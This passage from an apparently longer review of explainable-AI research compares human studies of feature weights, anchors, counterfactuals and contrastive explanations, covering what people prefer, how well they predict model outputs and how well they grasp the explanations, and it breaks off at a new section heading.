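It is also unclear whether people count causes at all. Pacer and Lombrozo gave each of 36 people one of two versions of the alien problem. In the simpler version, Tritchet's disease causes both symptoms, and Hummel's disease is one of several causes of Tritchet's. Participants chose between Tritchet's alone and Tritchet's caused by Hummel's, and 44% chose the longer explanation. In the other version, the symptoms appear only when the alien has both Tritchet's and Morad's, and Hummel's can cause both diseases. Participants chose between the alien developing the two diseases independently and Hummel's causing them. In this version, 83% chose the explanation with Hummel's, which involves three diseases instead of two.

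Participants may have assumed that two diseases seldom arise together by chance, so another experiment showed 291 people how often each combination occurred. Their choices then followed the frequencies in the simpler version, but in the other version they still leaned towards the three-disease explanation, as if its starting probability were 69% instead of 50%. Pacer and Lombrozo conclude that people try to minimise the number of unexplained causes.

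If they are right, neither weights nor subsets give people quite what they like. Both formats list features but can't show how one led to another. A human loan officer might say that the applicant lost her job, fell behind on her payments, and so ended up with high debts and a low score. This account includes more facts than the subset but leaves fewer of them unexplained.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how many effects there are to explain. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, compared three causal structures. The preference was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and it reversed in the third structure. A model's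 prediction is a single effect, so Lombrozo's 96% probably overstates the appeal of a short explanation for it.

Outside the laboratory, people often seem to want more causes. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) had people judge the quality of real explanations from online sources such as the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People preferred explanations that invoked more causal mechanisms, and simplicity did not predict their judgements. The researchers propose that people look for enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Making the outcome inevitable is close to the strict definition of a sufficient subset, but here it is a reason to add causes. A reader with this preference would probably reject a single feature that seemed too slight to produce the result, even if that feature alone were enough to determine the model's prediction.

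Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) try to account for both tendencies in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*. They propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. They found a stronger preference for simplicity when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only by chance, and a stronger one for physical systems than for social ones. A credit model is hard to classify in these terms because it is fixed arithmetic, but many people will think of a loan decision as a social matter.

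Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) argue in *Explanatory Preferences for Complexity Matching* that people expect an explanation to be as complex as the thing it explains. If so, users who think of AI as complicated would be less likely to prefer short subsets.

The best-known argument for brevity in explainable AI comes from Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller reports that people seldom expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a very large number, based on what they find abnormal and which alternative they have in mind. Designers often cite the review to support short explanations, and it counts against showing twenty bars. It gives weaker support to minimal sufficient subsets, because people don't select causes by checking whether they are sufficient. One of the bank applicant's two strict subsets pairs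 her low credit score with her good income, but hardly anyone would explain a refusal by mentioning a good income.

### Dividing five dollars

In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand the model, and they tested this on functions simple enough for anyone to understand. Participants read a story about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a set of questions. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the group earns max(5, 4, 0) = 5 dollars. Participants then divided the credit among the men.

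If the first man joins before the second, he adds 5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins first, he adds 4 and the first adds 1. Averaging these gives Shapley values of 3 for the first man and 2 for the second, and the third man gets 0. The most common human answer was also 3, 2, 0. People can reach it without thinking about the order of joining. Either of the first two men could have earned four of the dollars, so they split those equally, and the first man gets the fifth because only he could have earned it.

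Lundberg and Lee recruited 52 people for this task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They report only the most common answer, not how many people gave it. Because there are so many ways to divide five dollars, well under half of the participants could have given that answer.

The larger difficulty is that the story is about sharing money, which is the problem Shapley set out to solve, so it is not very surprising that people's answers resemble his. It seems mean to send the second man home with nothing when he did well, but that concern doesn't apply to the word "nice" in a film review. The instructions also required shares that added up to the total, so someone who thought the first man's score was enough by itself could express this only by giving him all five dollars, which sounds like a judgement about what the others deserve.

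A second task, with 30 people, was closer to a real model. A sickness score was 5 if a patient had a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. Lundberg and Lee found good agreement with SHAP here too, but anyone who split the score equally would also answer 1 and 1. The two tasks are reasonable evidence that when people have to divide credit, they often do so in line with Shapley values, but they don't show whether people want an explanation that divides credit.

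### Choosing between highlights

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, surveyed a much larger group, 455 Mechanical Turk workers. They showed the workers an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. The methods compared included LIME, SHAP, Anchors and one that displays the most similar training examples. The table gives the share of comparisons that each of these four won.

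| Explanation | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% |
| Anchors | 38.9% | 25.8% |
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% |

The margins of error are about 3 to 5 percentage points. Jeyakumar and colleagues also tested audio clips and heart recordings, but left out LIME and Anchors because neither was easy to adapt to such data. Participants again preferred similar examples by a wide margin.

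These figures pool each method's results against all its rivals, so they don't show how LIME and Anchors did against each other. On text, LIME won 70.4% of its comparisons with the three other methods, and Anchors won 25.8% of its own. Anchors is unlikely to have beaten LIME there, but the size of LIME's lead over it is unknown. On images, similar examples won nearly every comparison, which lowered every other method's share of wins. If LIME and Anchors each won a tenth of their comparisons with similar examples, and were compared equally often with all five rivals, they won roughly 57% and 46% of the rest, a modest gap.

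In the text comparison, people chose between two finished displays, so their apparently clear preference for LIME may not show that they prefer weights to rules. LIME coloured the words of a tweet by sentiment and showed the predicted probabilities beside them, while Anchors printed the words of the rule. In one of the paper's illustrations, the tweet includes the words "cooking with my", the prediction is "positive", and the anchor is the single word "with". Few people would choose that explanation, whatever they thought of rules in general.

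An explanation that people don't prefer may still be a correct account of the network. Jeyakumar and colleagues attribute LIME's success with text partly to how well its coloured words matched human intuition. They also note that if a network recognises an aeroplane by the sky around it, a method that highlights the sky is accurate, but people would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. Such preferences favour explanations that make the model look sensible. The researchers warn against concluding that the winning methods are inherently superior.

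Smaller polls have had mixed results. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 21 of 26 users preferred anchors to LIME, while *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found higher ratings for LIME.

### Rules and weights in matching designs

One way to deal with the difference in displays is to redesign them. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, did this for four methods applied to loan decisions: LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DICE. DICE produces counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the application that would reverse the decision. After three rounds of user testing, the designs shared colours, wording and a table of the applicant's details. In the final experiment, each participant saw all four methods, with an approved and a rejected application for each, while a camera tracked where they looked. Data from 19 participants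 were usable, and nearly all of these participants were students.

| | Anchors | DICE | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean usefulness grade | 5.08 | 5.30 | 6.50 | 7.08 |
| Mean rank | 1.84 | 2.47 | 2.74 | 2.95 |

The dissertation contradicts itself about the second row. A note in its table says that a lower rank is better, which would put Anchors first. But the caption of the matching chart says that a higher rank means a stronger preference, and the text calls Anchors the least preferred. The usefulness grades follow the same order as the ranks, so the note is probably wrong, which would mean that people preferred the two weight-based methods. The evidence for this preference is weak. The overall difference in ranks is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and no pair of methods differs significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In an earlier round, where each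 of 252 people saw only one method, satisfaction did not differ between methods either.

The interviews are more informative than the ranks. Thirteen people called the anchors simple and easy to understand, and eye-tracking showed that people spent less time on them, at least for approved loans, where the rules had only two conditions on average. But six people objected that the rules were too strict, because they thought the system ignored everything else about the applicant. Two complained of loopholes, because the rules seemed to let even an unemployed applicant get the money with the right account balance and loan purpose. Another thought that a system with such simple rules could not be AI, which is what one would expect from Lim and Oppenheimer's idea of matching complexity.

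Meza Martínez treats all of these as misinterpretations. The six were wrong to take a rule about one application as a description of the whole system, but the complaint about loopholes is more reasonable. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Designing Local Model-agnostic Explanation Representations*, a web page about the project, describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other attributes cannot alter the recommendation. That is too strong, since anchors hold only with a set probability, but the two participants drew the natural conclusion from it. They disliked what the rule seemed to reveal about the model and marked down the explanation.

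The journal version, *Does this Explanation Help?* (Meza Martinez, Nadj and colleagues, 2023), concludes that users do not necessarily prefer simple explanations. This conclusion is reasonable, but a sample of 19 people is small for the further claim that gender and experience with AI strongly influence preferences.

People do not always prefer feature weights. Meza Martínez's review of earlier work describes a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which fraud analysts compared LIME, SHAP and a third method. The analysts liked LIME least because its explanations showed too little variety in the features. Professionals who read dozens of explanations a day may care about things that a student would not notice in a single session.

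### How many features, and for which decision

Some studies vary the length of the explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used conjoint analysis, a method from market research. People make a series of choices between products that differ in several ways, and the analyst works out how much each property contributes to the appeal. In this study, people chose between explanations of why someone saw an online advertisement or was refused a loan. The explanations contained three or six features and named either specific items, such as a particular website, or general categories, such as sports websites.

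The explanations also came in three formats: a ranking of the features that contributed to the decision, a ranking that also included features counting against it, and a counterfactual. For the applicant at the invented bank, the counterfactual would be that she would have got the loan with an average credit score. A sufficient subset would instead tell her which features were enough for the refusal.

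The 216 people in the first study preferred six features to three for both kinds of decision. Their other preferences depended on the decision:

| | Online advertisement | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Format | ranking of contributing features only | no clear preference |
| Number of features | six | six |
| Type of feature | general categories | specific items |

For the refused loans, the number of features influenced people's choices more than the format or the type of feature did. For advertisements, the format mattered most, and people liked a ranking less when it included features that counted against showing the advertisement. This seems sensible, because someone who has just seen an advertisement has little use for reasons it might not have appeared.

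A second study, with 960 people, covered only loans and varied the amount and whether the bank approved the loan. People clearly preferred rankings to counterfactuals when the bank had approved the loan, but not when it had refused. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this, since a refused applicant can use a counterfactual to find out what to change. People again preferred six features to three, except for refusals of small loans, where the difference was not significant. Preferences about negative weights also shifted, and for approved loans, rankings with both positive and negative weights did at least as well as those with only one kind.

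The participants chose on behalf of fictional customers, with no loan of their own at stake. Six features is also a short list, so the results are weak evidence about how people would judge a chart with thirty bars. But they are evidence against the assumption that the shortest explanation is the most popular.

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, found something similar with even shorter explanations. They had 280 people rate explanations of credit decisions with one, two or three features. Fewer than 75% found the one-feature explanations understandable, compared with more than 80% for the longer ones, with slightly more people finding two features understandable than three. The number of features made a larger difference to whether people thought the explanation had enough detail. About 35% thought so with one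 feature, 50% with two and 60% with three.

The simplest explanations in this study had the form "Because X, the prediction is P". Liedeker and colleagues built them by taking the features with the largest LIME weights and leaving out the numbers. These explanations read like sufficient subsets, but nobody checked whether the chosen features were enough to keep the prediction, so the ratings only show how complete an explanation feels. People might still find real sufficient subsets incomplete. At the invented bank, the low credit score alone is enough for a refusal if the other features are set back to average, but these ratings suggest most people would want more detail. They might feel differently if the explanation added that the score would have been enough by itself. Neither Liedeker and colleagues nor Ramon and colleagues tested this.

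### Full or contrastive

The choice between a full account and a short selection also arises for software agents, which carry out sequences of actions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions, so one can list every factor behind an action. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you do that?" contains six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of the office and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee.

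A contrastive answer addresses a narrower question, such as why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. It keeps only the factors that separate the two options, which here are that the agent's own card was available and that the agent ranks using it above using someone else's. These factors are enough to explain the choice between the cards but not the whole action, so the answer is a selection in Miller's sense and not a sufficient subset.

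Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations on 104 people, using three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Participants first saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none, depending on their group. Later, everyone compared the two kinds side by side. They preferred the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the next two. They had no significant preference in the last two, though in the final scenario their opinions fell into two distinct groups.

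Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation disappoints people when it addresses an alternative they never considered. In the third scenario, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered why it had not tossed the pancake instead. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which is presumably what many people wanted to know. Feature weights could disappoint people for the same reason, since they too explain the difference between the output and a baseline that someone else chose.

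People's preferences were a poor guide to how the explanations affected them. The group that received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group that received full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a scale of 1 to 5. In the third and fourth scenarios, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both, but those who had received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation.

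## Predicting a model's behaviour from weights and from rules

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do, whatever they think of its explanations. Researchers test this with forward simulation, where people predict the model's output for new inputs, and counterfactual simulation, where they see an input with its output and predict the output for an altered version of that input. An explanation is useful if people predict better with it than without it.

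Suppose a loan officer at the invented bank knows that the refused applicant's Shapley values are 45 for her low credit score, 25 for her high debts and −10 for her good income, on top of a baseline of 20. To predict the decision if her debts were average, the officer subtracts 25 from the total of 80, gets 55 and expects another refusal. This is correct, although the true score would be 50. A colleague who knows only the anchor "low credit score and high debts" can't predict the decision, because the rule no longer applies.

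The next applicant has a low credit score, average debts and a very high income. The officer with the weights again gets about 55 points and predicts a refusal, but this applicant scores 40 and receives the loan. The colleague with the anchor again has no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Weights let people predict every case, sometimes wrongly, while a rule covers only some cases, so anyone comparing the two has to decide how much to penalise not answering.

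### The anchors experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One model predicted from census data (the Adult dataset) whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. For one model, each student looked through ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new cases. The student did the same after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Each student repeated these steps for the other model with the other kind of explanation.

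The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two pictures, choosing from five possible answers. They saw LIME explanations for one picture and anchors for the other, with 20 questions before the explanations and 20 after. In every task, they were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives human precision, which counts only attempted predictions, and human coverage, the share of cases attempted.

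| Task and number of explanations | Precision: LIME | Precision: anchors | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: anchors | Seconds per prediction: LIME | Seconds per prediction: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
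| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered, and they were faster in every task. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people find it much easier to see where an anchor applies than where a set of weights does. In the poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two were in fact more precise with anchors.

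However, the figures rest on few predictions. If half of the students saw each kind of explanation for the income model, each group faced 130 cases. The perfect score would then come from about 56 predictions (43.1% of 130) by 13 people. With a second explanation, LIME's precision rose by more than 20 points on the income data and fell by 25 points on the rearrest data, which looks more like noise than learning. Some of the speed may also come from abstaining, since people can quickly see that a rule doesn't apply.

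### The price of not answering

Precision leaves out abstentions, so it favours explanations that make people cautious. Two other scoring rules count every case. One counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the score is precision times coverage. The other counts it as a coin flip, which adds half of the abstention rate to that score. For one LIME explanation on the income data, precision was 0.683 and coverage was 0.892, so the first rule gives about 61% and the second about 66%.

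| | Abstentions wrong: no explanation | Abstentions wrong: LIME | Abstentions wrong: anchors | Coin flips: no explanation | Coin flips: LIME | Coin flips: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 44% | 61% | 43% | 54% | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two | | 71% | 54% | | 81% | 73% |
| Rearrest, one | 53% | 54% | 24% | 71% | 77% | 62% |
| Rearrest, two | | 46% | 43% | | 64% | 71% |

These figures are approximate because they multiply averages over people who may have abstained at different rates, but they show how much the result depends on the scoring. After one explanation on the income data, anchors score much higher than LIME on precision and slightly higher if abstentions count as coin flips, but clearly lower if abstentions count as wrong answers. On the rearrest data, LIME leads after one explanation under both ways of counting abstentions. After a second explanation, LIME leads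 under both on the income data, while the rearrest result depends on which is used. LIME also leads on both pictures, even if each abstention is credited with the one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.

After seeing one anchor on the rearrest data, people scored lower under both scoring rules than they had with no explanation. They attempted 63.5% of cases before seeing the anchor and only 24.6% afterwards. The coin-flip rule is probably too harsh, because people who had been 83% correct without an explanation could surely have done better than chance on some of the cases they skipped. But the anchor seems to have discouraged them from using what they already knew.

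Which method scores better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. Suppose a correct prediction earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong prediction loses some number of points. After one explanation on the income data, anchors score higher than LIME if the penalty is more than about 0.63 points. On the rearrest data, the penalty would have to be nearly 60 points, because people made very few mistakes with either method and answered twice as often with LIME. A heavy penalty might suit someone auditing a model for dangerous errors, but probably not a loan officer who has to tell every applicant something.

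People can make up for low coverage by collecting more anchors. In a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, a single anchor for one of the rearrest models covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten carefully selected ones covered about half. However, anchors can conflict if their conditions overlap and their predictions differ. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their selection procedure favours anchors with little overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their set-up on the income, rearrest and lending data and found conflicting anchors in every case. It used all the anchors for the validation data, not a selected few, so it doesn't show how often carefully selected anchors would conflict. But people who collect anchors one prediction at a time, as a loan officer might, don't select them to avoid overlap either.

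### Making everyone answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the option of abstaining. They argued that it favours overly specific explanations, and they added three other controls:

- The explained examples in the forward test were different from the test cases, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer.
- Participants first studied the same examples without explanations, so any later improvement could be put down to the explanations.
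- The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

The last control matters because a good model usually gives the correct answer. Someone who can recognise a positive film review will predict a good sentiment classifier's output fairly well without knowing anything about how it works.

Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. They predicted the outputs of a model of the same income data and of a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test,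 they could see the explanation of the original input while they predicted the output for the altered one. The model's prediction changed in half of the cases.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME and Anchors with three methods of their own. One showed a similar case from the training data, another showed a series of small edits that would change the prediction, and the third combined all the other methods. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for LIME and Anchors.

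| | Income data (70.7% before) | Film reviews (62.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 (p = .014) | +0.99 (p = .834) |
| Anchors | +5.01 (p = .234) | +1.71 (p = .704) |

LIME on the income data was the only clear success among the ten combinations of method and dataset. On the same dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues, who measured precision, had found anchors far ahead after one explanation but LIME slightly ahead after two. LIME's success here is not strong evidence that weights beat rules. Each estimate has a margin of error of almost nine points, so the six-point difference between LIME and Anchors could easily be chance. One p-value of .014 in ten comparisons isn't very surprising either.

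The figures in the table combine the forward and counterfactual tests. When Hase and Bansal separated the tests and combined the datasets, LIME gained 5.7 points in the forward test and Anchors gained 0.9. In the counterfactual test, LIME gained 5.3 points and Anchors gained 5.7. None of these four gains was statistically significant. On the film reviews, neither method showed a clear benefit in any form, and neither did all the explanations combined.

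Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME received higher ratings than Anchors on both the film reviews (4.78 against 3.86) and the income data (5.36 against 4.99). But people who rated an explanation highly were not noticeably more likely to predict the altered case correctly. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. A modest relationship is possible, but designers have little reason to use ratings in place of a prediction test.

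In a larger experiment, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people used highlighted regions of artificial time series to learn to predict a simulated classifier's output. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This suggests that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct, and users of real explanation methods seldom know whether they are.

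### When a condition no longer holds

Hase and Bansal give an example that shows why a sufficient condition can be of little help in a counterfactual test. The network classified this sentence as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the network classified as negative. (An algorithm made the alterations, and many of them don't read like real reviews.)

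The anchor for the original sentence was the word "bittersweet". While that word is present, the prediction will very probably stay positive. The altered sentence doesn't contain it, so the anchor gives no information about the new prediction. A reader might infer that the prediction changes once "bittersweet" is gone. That would be correct here, but the inference isn't valid, because other words could have kept the prediction positive.

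The refused applicant illustrates the same problem. In the strict sense of sufficiency, one of her minimal subsets is her low credit score and high debts. If her debts become average, that subset no longer applies, but a second subset, her low score and good income, still guarantees a refusal. An officer who had only the first subset would need the second to predict this refusal. Sufficient subsets can therefore support counterfactual predictions, but often only if the user has more than one.

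LIME didn't help with the bittersweet sentence either. The five words it listed all had weights smaller than 0.04 in size, compared with a baseline of 0.91. Three of those words were among the ones that changed, but their weights were far too small to make a flip in the prediction look likely. A reader who added up the numbers would have confidently but wrongly predicted "positive". Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after people saw an explanation, and no method improved accuracy.

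Weights were more helpful for a sentence that said a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". The altered sentence kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar word "bothers", so people could reasonably expect the prediction to stay the same. Among people who saw LIME or the similar-case method, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6. Two sentences can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that weights help people if the list includes the important words and otherwise mislead them.

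### Information or psychology?

People predict badly with an explanation either because it lacks the information they need or because they fail to use the information it contains. Simulated users can help to separate these possibilities. Ribeiro and colleagues programmed one to apply LIME's weights to every new case, and its precision ranged from 66% to 81% across nine combinations of dataset and model. Another predicted only when the weighted sum passed a cut-off, which they tuned so that its precision matched that of anchors, at 93% or more. Neither method then had consistently better coverage, as LIME covered more of the income data and anchors covered more of the lending data.

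This suggests that the weights often contained about as much usable information as the anchors, but they didn't indicate when a user should trust them. No real user could have tuned the cut-off this way, because tuning it required the test answers and the resulting cut-off varied between 67% and 91%.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict the income model's output from a person's details, with or without an explanation. The network learned how to use the explanations from training, without being given a method. They compared its accuracy with that of Hase and Bansal's participants.

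| | Program, 16 training examples | Program, 100 examples | Program, 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, full display | 94.2% | 100% | 100% | 81.9% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 91.8% | 96.3% | |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| No explanation | 82.3% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The program reproduced the human order of LIME, Anchors and no explanation. Boredom, habits and distaste for arithmetic can't affect a program's results, so LIME may have helped people more simply because it contained more information.

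The second row makes that conclusion doubtful. Hase and Bansal had displayed LIME's weights together with their sum and the output that LIME predicted, so Chen and colleagues gave the program all three. With the weights alone, the program did slightly worse than with anchors after 16, 32 or 100 examples, and did better only after 1,000, far more than any participant saw. The program received the anchors as a list of conditions, without the prediction that follows from them. Much of LIME's lead in the simulation therefore came from including its predicted output.

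The program also had an easier task than the people, because it saw each test case with an explanation of the prediction it had to guess. Hase and Bansal had deliberately prevented this. The human figures also combine forward and counterfactual tests. The matching order is therefore weak evidence about why people did better with LIME.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues allows a better comparison, because people and program had the same information and almost the same amount of practice. Mechanical Turk workers saw the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture, and had to say whether the price would rise if the length increased. The 20 people in each group practised on 15 items before the test. With LIME, people were right 69.4% of the time, while the program was right 94.5% of the time after 16 examples. LIME's weights contained the answer, so the 25-point gap has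 to do with psychology, or at least how people learn, and little to do with missing information.

A result for one kind of feature weight may not hold for another. People with SHAP values did no better than chance on the furniture task, and the program did little better. A LIME weight describes how the output changes near the input, which is what the question was about, whereas a Shapley value compares the input with a baseline. At the invented bank, the refused applicant's good income had a Shapley value of zero when absent features took values from the whole population, yet a very high income would have lowered her score by another 10 points.

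Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, object that the furniture task is synthetic and has only two variables, so its results may not apply to the problems developers face. They asked people with machine-learning experience whether an image classifier would change its prediction if part of the picture were blurred. Without explanations, participants were right 56.9% of the time. Two standard methods for highlighting important regions didn't significantly improve accuracy, and neither did an artificial "oracle", which followed simple rules and almost gave away the answer. Participants who had the oracle during the test were right 68.1% of the time, but with so few participants this improvement could be chance (p = .171). Participants interpreted the oracle's highlights in widely varying ways, even though the highlights were designed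 to be obvious.

People can also do better than a program. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 335 people on models of income, wine quality and forest cover. Some saw bars with signed weights, some saw only how strongly each feature supported the prediction, and some saw no explanation. The researchers trained three kinds of program on the same ten examples each person had studied. On the income data, all three did worse than people when signed weights were available. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the programs couldn't learn to add up the weights from so few examples, whereas people already know that the longer bars should determine the prediction.

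Simulations can therefore identify explanations that contain too little information, but they can't predict how well people will use those that contain enough. As substitutes for people, language models have the advantage of already knowing how to add and read, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanations. When they do, we can learn little from their accuracy about whether the explanations helped.

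### Reading a rule and remembering it

The most direct recent comparison is *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same team. In it, 340 people predicted whether neural networks would classify wine as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The classes were labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2" to stop people from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. One group saw a linear formula with a factor for each attribute. Another saw a small decision tree, in which each path from top to bottom is an if-then rule. A third group sometimes saw one and sometimes the other. The formula and the tree were equally accurate, each agreeing with the network on 90% of cases.

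On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy to 63.9%, on a task where guessing would give 50%. On the wine data, hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 63.9%, while people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% from memory. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset.

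Rawshan and colleagues think the tree probably succeeded with mushrooms because the attributes there combine in less linear ways and the tree was slightly smaller. Interviews with 24 other students help explain the effect of memory. To use a tree from memory, people must recall an attribute, its threshold and the next branch, and one error can send them down the wrong path. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Students who had learned the weights often forgot the numbers but remembered which attributes pushed towards which type, and that was usually enough.

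This may help to explain why Anchors helped so little in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where people had to predict from memory and some complained that they couldn't retain what they had learned. It may also explain some of the success of anchors in the original experiment, since one or two short rules are easy to remember. No one has tested either explanation directly. But in the *CoAX* experiments, people who had practised with either kind of bars generally predicted better after the bars were gone than people who had never seen any, which supports the idea that people retain something from seeing weights.

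These results don't fully apply to explanations of single predictions. The tree and the formula describe the whole model, so a person whose case fails one condition can follow another branch, whereas an anchor has none. The 340 participants had also passed a comprehension test that 300 others failed, so they were better than average at reading the displays.

In the counterfactual part of *Rules or Weights?*, people had to change the network's prediction by altering one attribute as little as possible. On the wine data, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. The success rates did not differ significantly on the mushroom data. People with rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past a remembered threshold. That would change the tree's prediction but often not the network's, because the two switched from one type to the other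 at different values, even though they agreed on most cases.

An anchor could cause the same mistake. If a borrower's anchor for "bad loan" is a FICO score of 649 or less, the rule would no longer apply once the score reached 650, but the model might still predict a bad loan.

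## Identifying what the model relied on

Someone who remembers the anchor perfectly may still be wrong to expect the model's decision to change at 650. Comprehension, unlike prediction, requires only that people correctly read the explanation on the screen. Two comparisons of comprehension published in 2025 reached opposite results. In one, people who saw rules were best at identifying the features behind a prediction. In the other, people who saw LIME did best and people who saw anchors did worst.

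### Ticking the features

Delaunay's doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (2024), gives detailed figures for the first comparison, which Delaunay and colleagues published as a paper the following year. They trained one neural network on data with 15 features to sort people into four classes from underweight to obese, and another on data with eight features to sort American defendants into four levels of risk of reoffending.

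For each dataset, six groups saw predictions with one type of explanation (LIME weights, an anchor or a counterfactual) in one format (a bar chart or a bulleted list). A seventh group, the control, saw only the predictions. Each group had 20 people, for a total of 280 across the datasets. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

Each participant judged four people. They first guessed the class themselves, then saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and ticked the features that the model had used. The researchers compared the ticks with the features named in the explanation. Precision was the share of ticked features that the explanation had named, and recall was the share of named features that the participant had ticked. Someone who ticked two features, both from a list of three, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of two thirds.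 (This precision has nothing to do with the precision of an anchor or with human precision.)

On the obesity data, median precision was 0.9 with rules and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, no better than in the control group. LIME's feature weights fell in between, with medians above 0.5 on both datasets. The type of explanation affected precision on both datasets (p < 0.001), but it affected recall only on the obesity data. There, people who saw weights or rules found more of the named features with text than with a chart, while people who saw counterfactuals did better with the chart.

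Delaunay concludes that rules are the most effective way to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Ticked boxes are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Delaunay acknowledges that what-if questions or predictions about new examples might test a deeper understanding.

The rules in this study were also unusual in showing how much confidence each condition added. An anchor normally lists its conditions without ranking them. In one example, a family history of obesity predicted "obese" with 50% confidence by itself. Adding an age between 23 and 26 raised this to 71%, and adding a lack of physical activity raised it to 90%. The chart showed these steps as stacked bars, so participants got something close to a short additive explanation along with the rule. Unlike Shapley values, the bars reflect a single order of adding the features, and another order could have changed their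 lengths. Even so, one participant who had seen rules wanted to know which characteristics "had the most weighting".

### Six displays of a biased model

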